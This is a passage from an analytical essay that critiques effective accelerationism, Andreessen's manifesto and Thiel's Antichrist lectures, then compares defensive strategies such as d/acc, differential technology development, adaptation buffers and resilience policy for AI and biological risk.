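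Verdon's own favourite example suggests otherwise. He praises San Francisco's start-up investors for encouraging variance and earning huge returns from a few extreme successes. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 companies, of which 99 fail and one pays back $200 million. The investor has doubled the money, because no failure could cost more than $1 million. The strategy would have been ruinous if one failure had cost $1 billion. Limited liability caps losses, at least for the investor, without capping gains. Verdon's answer is stronger where nobody can tell beforehand which experiments might end in disaster, as may be true of some AI research. It is much weaker when applied to an experiment designed to make a deadly virus more contagious.

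### From physics to values

Even if every factual claim in the *Notes* were true, it would not follow that anyone should speed the process up. A reader of the post made this point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her death and that the nutrients in her body should feed younger living things. The doctor is right about the nitrogen cycle, but that gives the woman no reason to refuse treatment.

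One reply Verdon has developed since 2022 is that resistance is pointless, since people "don't actually have the power to stop progress". But in the interview where he said this, he also worried that a world government would stifle progress and said he would rather die than let that happen. If progress can be stopped, people have a choice about it and need a reason to choose one way or the other.

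He also offers a practical reason to accelerate, which is that individuals and societies that slow down will lose out to those that do not. He sums this up as "accelerate or die". This is a better argument because it appeals to survival, which most people already want. Verdon imagines an asteroid destroying a slow civilisation that never built the means to deflect it, but a fast civilisation could destroy itself long before any asteroid arrived. Whether moving faster improves the chance of survival depends on the technology.

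His most philosophical reply is that e/acc has a more objective standard than its rivals. He dislikes the view that people should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, because he thinks it leads to slot machines and drugs. He sees pain as only a noisy signal that something threatens an organism's persistence, so he thinks it would be better to measure persistence directly, or the capture of free energy that makes persistence possible. For a whole civilisation, he uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use.

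Energy isn't more valuable than happiness just because it is easier to measure. A patient who has a tooth out under general anaesthetic accepts a tiny extra risk of death to avoid pain that would soon have passed. If pain mattered only as a warning about survival, the patient would be making a mistake. Verdon himself wants to avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future, although he also says that suffering is not an objective thing in physics. He compares critics who want to keep humans at the centre to those who attacked Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. But Galileo corrected a belief about the Earth's location, and people who value humans most, like parents who love their children, are not making a claim about location.

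Some supporters don't rely on the physics at all and use the "will of the universe" to express a hope they already had. Turing Church, for example, agrees that people should align with that will, but says that explaining life and consciousness may need a new physics very different from today's.

Surprisingly, Verdon's standard can also justify delay. Suppose a civilisation could one day capture the Sun's whole output for a billion years. Starting ten years late would lose one part in 100 million of that energy, so the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of getting there by more than about one in 100 million. This is Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed, with energy in place of lives. Verdon also says he wants to maximise the "coherence time of civilization", meaning how long it lasts. That aim sounds very much like existential security, though he would be content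 for machines to inherit it. He expects central control to shorten civilisation's lifespan, but this is a claim about institutions and doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

### Crude models and single points of failure

Verdon gives several reasons for that expectation. Officials rely on simple models that leave out most of the consequences of a new rule. They see only part of what is happening, and information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy. If someone corrupts the people at the top, the whole system fails. Much of this restates Hayek's knowledge problem. Verdon adds that even perfect surveillance would not solve it, because any model officials could understand would be too simple for a society that keeps changing.

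Verdon's main example in 2023 was covid. China imposed one policy on the whole country, he said, while American states tried different policies and found the best balance much faster. But by the end of 2021, China had officially recorded fewer than 5,000 deaths and the United States more than 800,000. Infected people also crossed state borders, so the states were not running separate trials. Verdon has a stronger case for 2022. Central control had worked well while the task was to stop one virus from spreading, but the Chinese government responded badly when conditions changed. It kept its lockdowns long after vaccines had weakened the case for them, then dropped them abruptly in December, when many old people still lacked full protection.

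The complaint about crude models applies mainly to controllers who try to steer a society towards a particular result. A rule that only blocks one kind of harm can be very crude and still work. A fuse cuts the power when the current gets too high, whether the plug belongs to a kettle or a lamp. A ban on selling smallpox virus to the public likewise doesn't require anyone to predict the future of biology. But a plan to manage the pace of all AI research would need a far better model than anyone has.

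Verdon prefers local control, in which a company that notices a problem earns a reward for fixing it. But local decision-makers also lack relevant information. A laboratory knows its own experiments better than any ministry does, yet it has little reason to study how an escaped virus would affect people on another continent, and it earns nothing by protecting them.

The danger of single points of failure is the best part of Verdon's argument. As in Somin's example of a world government, people who want to abuse a central authority over AI might have only a small chance of taking control of it each year, but that chance becomes large over several decades, whatever the authority's founders intended. Verdon thinks such an authority would attract those people. He makes the same complaint about companies, and says that Anthropic, whose leader he considers a good person, has already lost control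 over how its most powerful model is used because the American government took an interest in it. He and Hsu also argue that a complete ban on advanced AI would mean policing every computer in every basement. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a rule for the largest data centres, as long as training the most capable models still requires them.

His remedy is to spread AI widely, partly through openly released models, so that no one can dominate everyone else. This may well prevent a dictatorship, but it does nothing to stop a single user from causing a disaster. Equal power keeps the peace only where defence is roughly as easy as attack, which Buterin aims to achieve through d/acc.

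Engineers also avoid single points of failure by using several independent safeguards. In DNA screening, the firm that makes a sequence could check the order, and the customer's institution could check the experiment. If each misses one dangerous order in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. Someone who corrupted one would still have to get past the other, and neither would have power over the rest of biology. But if both used the same incomplete list of pathogens, a sequence missing from the list would get past both.

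## Manifestos that name precaution as the enemy

Effective accelerationism reached a much wider public through Marc Andreessen, who helped write the first popular web browser and co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he dismissed four common fears about AI, including extinction, and accepted a fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he extended the argument to technology in general. The manifesto's list of "patron saints" includes Verdon's pseudonym and bayeslord, along with Hayek, Postrel and Deutsch. Andreessen took much of his economics from Hayek but went further than Hayek or Postrel by treating caution about technology as an enemy.

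### Whether code can be dangerous

In the June essay, Andreessen called the fear of extinction a category error. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied a week later in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He pointed out that people often lose control of what they build, and that the scientists behind the Chernobyl reactor did not want a meltdown. If AI becomes as powerful as Andreessen hopes, mistakes in controlling it will matter more.

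In notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs complained of a bait and switch: Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor when he describes the benefits, but treats AI as only code when he discusses the dangers. Whether AI is alive matters less than either description suggests, since a virus can kill millions without wishing to. By April 2026, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), Andreessen was discussing breakthroughs in coding agents, programs that, unlike a toaster, work towards a goal through many steps. Users need to know whether they would have approved those steps, whether or not the program can be said to want the goal.

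Andreessen also asked what evidence would prove the fear wrong and how anyone would know that danger was near. These are fair questions, and supporters of an AI treaty with no end date answer them badly. The questions are a reason to prefer measures with a stated trigger, such as a test of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, but they don't justify doing nothing.

Andreessen's argument about slippery slopes is weaker. He wrote that once a system exists to restrict the worst content, pressure groups will inevitably demand more restrictions, and he offered social media as proof. But in January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, where Andreessen is a board member, ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed several of its speech rules. The people in charge could loosen the rules when they wanted to, as with the guidelines on recombinant DNA.

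The essay a16z published takes a more moderate line on misuse. Andreessen agreed that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but argued that a ban would require a world government to watch every computer. He preferred to enforce existing laws, since making a bioweapon is already a crime, and to use AI for defence against cyberattacks and disease. Using AI for defence is a good proposal, but enforcing existing laws relies on punishment, which may come too late to stop an engineered virus and may not deter someone willing to die. A law against bioweapons also does not, by itself, require firms that sell DNA to check their orders.

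Andreessen thought the greatest risk was that China would win the AI race, and wanted the West to develop AI as fast as possible. Patel answered that much of the harm from a Chinese victory would come from China's neglect of alignment. If so, an American company that neglected alignment to get ahead would create some of the same danger.

### Growth, markets and the losses a company cannot pay

In the manifesto, Andreessen names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth forever, because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. Most economists would broadly agree that better technology explains most of the long-run rise in income per person. But he also claims that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that technology can solve any material problem. Some of his own examples needed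 more than invention. Vaccines, for instance, ended smallpox only after governments and the World Health Organization organised campaigns to find cases and vaccinate the people around them.

Andreessen argues in the manifesto that markets discipline sellers, who must improve or go out of business if customers stay away. This works if customers can see what is wrong with a product and are the ones it harms. In *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Andreessen never mentions thalidomide or Chernobyl, or the airworthiness rules that make flying so safe. Thalidomide, a sedative introduced in the 1950s, damaged the limbs of about 10,000 babies before doctors traced the cause. American doctors could not have discovered the fault by comparing drugs on the market, but most American families escaped because an official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide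 without better evidence.

Marcus also wrote that the manifesto cites no empirical study. That is slightly unfair, because Andreessen reports the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. The rest goes to other people, so Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". The figure partly supports him, since companies that keep so little of the benefit may invent less than society would like.

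But companies may also bear only a small share of the harm. Suppose a product would be worth $100 billion to society, of which its maker would keep $2 billion, but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $200 billion, so society loses $100 billion on average. The maker can lose only what it owns, say $50 billion, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion and it gains about $1.5 billion on average by launching the product. The prospect of being punished by the market after a disaster therefore gives the maker too little reason to prevent one.

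### Deaths from delay

Andreessen's most quoted claim is that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that this "is a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* argued that his passage on how AI could save lives would have made a powerful case against slowing innovation if he had not gone on to list his enemies.

Andreessen's claim is partly right, because the victims of a false alarm are invisible. If regulators delay a treatment, some patients die of the disease it would have treated, and their families may never learn that help was possible. If regulators approve a treatment that kills people, newspapers name the victims, so officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to delay too long.

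He then ignores the opposite error, which is releasing a dangerous system too soon. Suppose an AI system for choosing medicines would save 10,000 lives a year, but trials would delay it by two years, during which 20,000 people would die whom it could have saved. Suppose also that the system may have a hidden fault that would kill 500,000 people before anyone noticed, and that the trials would find it. If the chance of a fault is 2 per cent, immediate release would kill 10,000 people on average, and the trials do more harm than good. If the chance is 6 per cent, immediate release would kill 30,000 on average, and the trials do more good than harm. At 4 per cent, the expected deaths are equal. In Bostrom's models, which also count the people who die while waiting for superintelligence, some delay is still often best.

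"Murder" is also the wrong word. An investor who puts $10 million into a video game company instead of a malaria vaccine fails to prevent some deaths, but nobody calls this murder. And if a regulator murders the patients who die waiting for a trial to finish, then a developer who skips the trial also murders the patients who die from a fault it would have caught.

Andreessen has since argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, including regulation and infrastructure (*Beyond P(doom)*, Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). On the April podcast, he said that eight billion people are slow to adapt, so change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect. These remarks weaken his claim that any slowing of AI kills people. If hospitals cannot use a new diagnostic system until a law changes in five years, developers could take six months longer to finish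 it without any patients dying as a result. Changing the law sooner would then save more lives than hurrying the developers.

### Twelve names for one enemy

In the manifesto's section on enemies, Andreessen writes that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life for six decades. He gives the campaign twelve names, including existential risk, sustainability, the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, the precautionary principle, tech ethics, risk management and de-growth. He says many of the campaign's ideas derive from communism.

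People who use these names disagree about growth. Supporters of de-growth want rich economies to produce less. The Sustainable Development Goals include a target of at least 7 per cent annual growth for the poorest countries. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and Andreessen also names stagnation as his enemy. Risk management is part of the daily work of banks, insurers and venture capitalists.

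The link between communism and opposition to growth is also weak, because Soviet planners admired heavy industry and giant engineering projects. Andreessen tells readers to look up the Aral Sea as a warning about what technologically stagnant societies do to nature. The sea shrank because planners diverted its rivers to grow more cotton. That failure supports Hayek's criticism of central planning, but the planners were not trying to stop growth.

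Andreessen also claims that people invented the precautionary principle to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power. Kaivanto traces it to worries about pollution and the climate. The West German government that adopted it was planning many more reactors after the 1973 oil crisis. German law already required precautions at nuclear plants, and in 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld that law in a case about a reactor at Kalkar. The court held that citizens must accept the small risk that remains once operators have taken every practical precaution. Opponents of nuclear power did use precautionary arguments later, but that doesn't show that the principle was invented for this purpose.

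Axios suggested a kinder reading of the list. Andreessen put the twelve names in quotation marks, perhaps to signal that the concepts are sound but institutions have taken them too far. His own firm has a code of ethics, and Meta employs many people in trust and safety. On this reading, he objects to particular abuses, and some evidence supports him, such as the use of American environmental reviews to block solar farms. But he would then have to show who abused each concept and how. Some supporters answered that a manifesto is meant to rally people who already agree, so readers shouldn't expect careful distinctions. That excuses the style, but governments still need those distinctions when they write rules.

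404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone opposes technology itself. It quoted Brian Merchant, who wrote a book about the Luddites and said that these English textile workers objected to being forced into factories for lower wages, not to machinery in general. The Luddites wanted a say in how companies used a technology, and Andreessen's market would have given a say only to people with money to spend.

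Andreessen has mostly given his public answers in conversations with people who agree with him. In a podcast that October, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) took questions from listeners and discussed how technology could help marginalised communities. That partly answers Marcus's complaint that Andreessen lacks respect for people less wealthy than himself, but not the complaint about thalidomide.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

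Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, expresses the fear of world government in religious terms. He did so in interviews and in four off-the-record lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, parts of which the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian* reported from recordings. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a false saviour who rules the world before its end. Thiel thinks older stories about the Antichrist do not explain why people would hand over so much power, and his answer is that they would be afraid. A leader who talked constantly about nuclear war, engineered viruses, climate change and AI could promise "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters, in return for control over science everywhere.

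Thiel acknowledges the dangers. *One World or None*, a 1946 book by American atomic scientists, argued that only international control could prevent a nuclear catastrophe. Thiel recasts the choice in its title as Antichrist or Armageddon, and wants a narrow path between the two. He thinks the Antichrist is the more neglected danger. In one lecture he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and named Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of the type. Thiel had been an important early donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

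Thiel's evidence is partly economic. He believes that progress outside computing slowed sharply after about 1970, and he blames this largely on fear of technology. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that transport had stopped getting faster and that medicine had made no progress against dementia in 40 or 50 years. He also argues that a form of world regulation already exists, since other countries defer to American regulators on drugs and reactors, and governments track money across borders through tax treaties and sanctions. He draws further evidence from literature in an essay written with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine *First Things*, which discusses Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* and the comic *Watchmen*, in which a man stages an attack by a fake alien to frighten the superpowers into peace.

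Novels can show only that a plot is imaginable, not that it is likely. The claim about regulators is better, and resembles Hanson's observation that they copy one another, but Thiel exaggerates it. He told Douthat that nobody could simply design a small reactor and build it in Argentina, because Argentina would defer to the United States. But Argentina has its own nuclear regulator, and in 2014 the country began building a small reactor of its own design. The project stalled mainly for lack of money.

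The history of nuclear weapons is a more direct test. No threat has frightened more people for longer, yet the American plan of 1946 for an international atomic authority failed within months. Governments later agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere and to limit the spread of the weapons, but they kept their armies and their independence. So far, fear of a global catastrophe has mostly produced narrow treaties. A worse scare, perhaps after an attack with an engineered virus, could lead governments to give up more of their power, and preventing such an attack would be one way to avoid that risk.

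Douthat pointed out that an Antichrist who wanted to impose order might use the surveillance and military technology Thiel invests in. Thiel replied that there were many possible scenarios and that he did not think he was doing this. His answer was weak, and the objection is serious because a company or country with far better AI than everyone else could take over the world without making anyone afraid of technology, as Forethought's note on world government describes.

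Thiel's argument also gives people no way to tell a true warning from a false one. A tyrant who exaggerated the danger of a virus would sound much like an honest virologist, so people have to examine the virus and the proposed remedy. Thiel's fear is reasonable if the remedy gives one authority permanent control over science, and Somin and Caplan reach the same fear without any theology. But a list of dangerous DNA sequences doesn't give anyone the means to rule the world.

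### Accelerationists in American politics

Thiel spent $15 million supporting JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and Andreessen backed Donald Trump in 2024. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at a16z, then became a White House adviser on AI. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The two networks spent $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety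 law and was seeking a Democratic nomination for Congress (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the November 2026 general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost.

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen divided supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear a danger, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the rules, as illegal sellers of alcohol did under Prohibition. Investors who profit from having fewer rules can be just as selfish. 404 Media made this point about Andreessen, and Anthropic could also gain if regulation burdened its smaller competitors. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies and their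 leading backers, on both sides, had given over $180 million to political groups before the election. These interests are a good reason to check the donors' claims, but they cannot show whether a particular delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. The election results cannot show this either. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres, and Graham's opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", but objecting to a data centre near one's home is not a judgement on the precautionary principle.

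## Speeding up defensive technology instead of slowing everything

Andreessen and the people he calls enemies mostly argue about how fast technology should advance. Other writers think the order of inventions matters more. They accept that some technologies could cause a catastrophe, but they distrust any authority strong enough to stop them all, so they want people to build defences sooner.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

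### Changing the order of inventions

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* starts from Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually gain every important capability that technology allows, unless research more or less stops. If so, a ban can only postpone a dangerous invention, but people can still influence what arrives before it. Sandberg sees no strong reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

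He describes three ways one technology can make another less dangerous. It can modify the dangerous technology, as code locks do for nuclear weapons, limit its harm without modifying it, as seat belts do, or replace it, as solar panels replace coal. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recommended that governments and funders look for such opportunities across a range of technologies. This requires predicting what a technology will do and influencing when it arrives, and they found that both are sometimes possible. They offered the approach as one consideration among several, and renamed it "risk-sensitive innovation" in the journal version (Sandbrink et al., 2024).

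Sandberg's history of bans explains why he prefers to speed up defensive technology. Canada banned margarine for most of the years from 1886 to 1949, largely to please dairy farmers, and the American government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. Bans worked better, though never perfectly, when a technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could decide.

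Speeding up defensive technology also needs less agreement than withholding dangerous technology. If ten laboratories must all withhold something dangerous, and each has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it and releasing it, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. But if ten funders consider a useful defence, and each has only a 30 per cent chance of seeing its value and paying for it, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will.

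Money can considerably change how quickly a technology develops. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by 89 per cent. Governments that subsidised early panels brought those doublings forward. Cryptographers are now trying to speed up the adoption of encryption that can resist quantum computers, so that it is in use before anyone builds a machine able to break today's codes.

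### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, connected this strategy to the dynamists' fear of central power. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) appeared a month after Andreessen's manifesto and expresses much of the same enthusiasm for technology. Buterin thinks that even a ten-year delay to technology would be extremely harmful, and that American drug regulators are far too cautious. But he denies that markets automatically repair the damage technology does. He argues that the ozone layer is recovering because governments and scientists deliberately acted to save it.

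He calls his alternative d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He links defence to democracy because he thinks people who can protect themselves don't need a powerful protector. Switzerland can leave most decisions to its cantons and referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade, whereas no similar system developed on the open Eurasian steppes. Similarly, secure computers reduce the need to pursue every hacker across borders, and quick vaccines reduce the need for lockdowns.

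Buterin divides defence into four areas. Large-scale physical defence includes supplies of food, power and communications that keep working when trade breaks down, since he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from such breakdowns. Small-scale physical defence means protection from disease. Cyber defence deals with attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, such as the theft of a password. Information defence deals with cases where they may not agree, such as a misleading news story. One of his examples is Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X when users from different political camps approve them.

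A year later, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) explained what goes wrong if people drop defence, decentralisation or acceleration from the idea. Decentralised acceleration without defence, which is roughly what e/acc's founders want, leaves everyone exposed to whoever attacks first. Centralised defence fails if the central authority is the source of the danger, and Buterin notes that government-funded research may have caused the covid pandemic. Defence without acceleration fails over time, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

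Some evidence suggests that others share Buterin's distrust of monopolies. In nine online polls, he asked whether people would rather have advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or controlled by a single group with a ten-year lead. The delay won all nine, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not typical of the public, but many are technology enthusiasts, so one might have expected them to dislike a delay.

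### Cleaning the air

Indoor air is a good test of d/acc because cleaner air protects people from many viruses, including ones nobody has identified yet. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin compares cleaning indoor air to the engineering that made drinking water safe from cholera. Balvi, a research fund he supports, has paid for air filters and work on far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin.

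In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air depends on how fast ventilation, filters or light remove it, which engineers measure in air changes per hour. In 2022 the physicist Ewan Eadie and colleagues sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber that had three air changes an hour. Five far-UVC lamps, kept within American safety limits for skin, reduced the live bacteria as much as another 184 air changes an hour would have, cutting their level by 98.4 per cent.

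Filters are less powerful but much cheaper. Engineers in California tested a home-made air cleaner, a household fan with filters taped around it, that cost about $75. It delivered at least 1,000 cubic metres of clean air an hour, enough to add five air changes an hour in a 200-cubic-metre classroom.

Suppose that a pupil in that classroom has a 30 per cent chance of catching a virus from the air when there are three air changes an hour. The standard formula for airborne infection then gives a chance of

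1 − 0.7^(3/8) ≈ 12.5 per cent

with the home-made cleaner. Lamps as effective as those in the chamber would reduce it to about 0.6 per cent.

Results in real buildings are much worse than this. People also infect one another at close range, at home and on buses, where the classroom's equipment doesn't help. A randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found only about a tenth fewer respiratory infections, and its main analysis could not rule out chance. Far-UVC lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs. The cheapest cost around $500 each in 2025, so five would cost over 30 times as much as the fan and filters.

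Even a modest effect could be valuable in combination with other measures, because an epidemic shrinks once each case causes fewer than one new case on average. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that fades away because buildings already filter their air and 60 per cent of people wear masks or stay at home when a cheap sensor detects the virus. Suppose that each case would otherwise infect three people and that clean air reduces this to 1.8. If 60 per cent of people then prevent four-fifths of the infections they would have caused, the figure becomes

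1.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.94,

and the outbreak dies out. Whether clean air can achieve a cut as large as the one from 3 to 1.8 is the main uncertainty, and the Australian trial gives little reason to assume it.

Air cleaning also shows why markets may neglect defence. A building's owner pays for the filters, but many of the people the filters protect never enter the building. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that Buterin's first essay did not say which market changes would steer inventors towards defence. Buterin's second essay partly answers this by proposing to pay for open projects through funds that no single group controls. In one scheme, jurors compare two projects at a time and competing AI models extend their judgements to the rest. He prefers small comparisons because people are bad at large ones. In a well-known study, participants offered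 about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000.

### Adaptation buffers

A defence helps only if it is ready in time. In her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time available to prepare for a dangerous AI ability an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will have the ability, and ends when models with it are widely available.

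The buffer exists because the best model of each year tends to cost more to train than the last, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Suppose the first model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen costs $100 million to train, and a terrorist group can spend $100,000. The group can afford its own model after three years if the cost falls by 90% a year, or after five if it falls by 75%.

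Toner therefore considers permanent restrictions on access hopeless. She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She would use the buffer to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, develop broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, and help power companies and other essential services secure their computers. She also supports short delays before companies release the most capable models openly, and tests that reveal dangerous abilities earlier, because both lengthen the buffer.

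The extra time matters most when a defence is nearly ready. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. That buffer may be shorter than she hoped. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Toner admits that a short buffer might not be enough, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. Although humanity has long experience of adapting to new weapons, it has never had to adapt to machines more capable than itself.

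### Resilience in "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about such machines. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a powerful technology that will spread through society gradually, and they regard a catastrophic loss of control as speculative. They want policy to focus on resilience, by which they mean acting before a shock to reduce its harm. Wildavsky used the word differently, mostly to mean coping with dangers after they appear.

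In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI might weaken, such as a free press. The second builds the ability to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government. The third consists of direct defences, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for software makers who use AI to find flaws. They expect these three groups to be useful however AI develops. The fourth, which includes open models and competition among regulators, helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can withdraw an open model after people have copied it.

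Their best evidence comes from computer security. The 2026 essay points out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding many software flaws, and that anyone can download them. Attackers could have gained most, but software companies used the tools on their own code, which they could examine more closely than outsiders. AI has made this work cheap. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. The average cost was about $150 per task.

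But a repair protects only those who install it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, such as when computer worms were new and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also explain that governments neglect resilience, even though it restricts nobody, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a restriction on AI companies may need only an order from the president. These obstacles are a serious weakness in a strategy that depends on finishing before the buffer ends.

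### If the defences are late

Buterin found one criticism of his first essay especially persuasive: if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to build good defences, so somebody must also slow the dangerous work. *d/acc* proposes two measures for that case.

The milder one is legal liability. Buterin would first hold liable the people who use an AI system, because they decide what it does, and then the companies that supply or develop it, because users may be unable to pay. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. A water company would then have a strong reason to secure its pumps. But no company could pay for a global disaster, and the rule might fall hardest on hospitals and schools that could not afford better security.

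If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Makers of industrial AI chips would build in a device that stops the chip unless it receives three signatures every week, each from a different international body. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its own army. The scheme would not cover home computers.

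The scheme is more targeted than an unlimited treaty because it has a time limit and covers only large machines. But its trigger is vague, since Buterin mentions only "warning signs" of catastrophic behaviour. It also brings back some of the central power that d/acc tries to avoid, because any one of the three bodies could stop every chip by refusing to sign. If each has a 2 per cent chance a year of being taken over by someone who would abuse this power, the chance that at least one is taken over is about 6 per cent a year. The abuser could hold the world's AI to ransom but could not keep it running for private use, so the scheme is less dangerous than a monopoly.

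Buterin calls both measures "temporary stopgaps". He expects laptops to be able to do what a supercomputer does today in about five years, so people would have to use the time gained to build better defences.

### Lions, lambs and dominant recipes

In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could sort useful techniques from harmful ones, because the two are too closely related to "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, quotes this and applies it to devices that connect brains to computers. Buterin hopes these devices will help people keep up with AI, but Nielsen warns that they could also create new opportunities for misuse. Buterin argued in his first essay that unclear cases don't make a principle useless, just as arguments about taxes don't make the idea of freedom useless. He wants tools that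 are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. An air filter easily meets that standard. A program that finds software flaws meets it only if defenders get it first and act on what it finds, and a brain implant may not meet it at all.

Followers of Hayek can object that nobody knows enough to choose which technologies to speed up. Two of Sandberg's examples support them. Hiram Maxim thought his machine gun would make war impossible, and Soviet censors allowed a physicist to publish work on how surfaces reflect radar, which American engineers then used to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg answers that prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. It is easy to see, for example, that making a virus more contagious is risky. People who disagree about what a technology will do may also agree on what would make it safer. Funding the wrong defence also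 does less harm than banning the wrong technology, since a funder who backs a useless filter loses some money, but patients may die if an official bans a useful drug. The knowledge problem is therefore a much weaker objection to funding defences than to deciding which research to stop.

The hardest cases are those with no defence. Nielsen calls a cheap, simple method that would let a small group do catastrophic damage a "recipe for ruin", and he calls a recipe dominant if it is extremely difficult to defend against, whatever else people have invented. A dominant recipe is therefore a kind of black ball. He thinks an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth is logically possible but implausible, and that self-copying machines that consume their surroundings are more plausible. Suppressing the research that leads to either one may be the only protection against it.

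Buterin's examples of past success do not cover such cases. Smog and ozone loss did their damage over decades, so people had time to notice and respond. His pause on computing power might delay an AI that was about to discover a dominant recipe, but it would not provide a defence. Sandberg's history suggests that a narrow ban might hold for a long time if the recipe needed a large and expensive laboratory, but neither a narrow ban nor a defence would work if it needed only a kitchen. Bostrom proposes his surveillance system for that last situation, and the case for building it depends heavily on how likely such a recipe is, which nobody knows.

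## AI safety rules tested against the charge of stasis, 2023–2026

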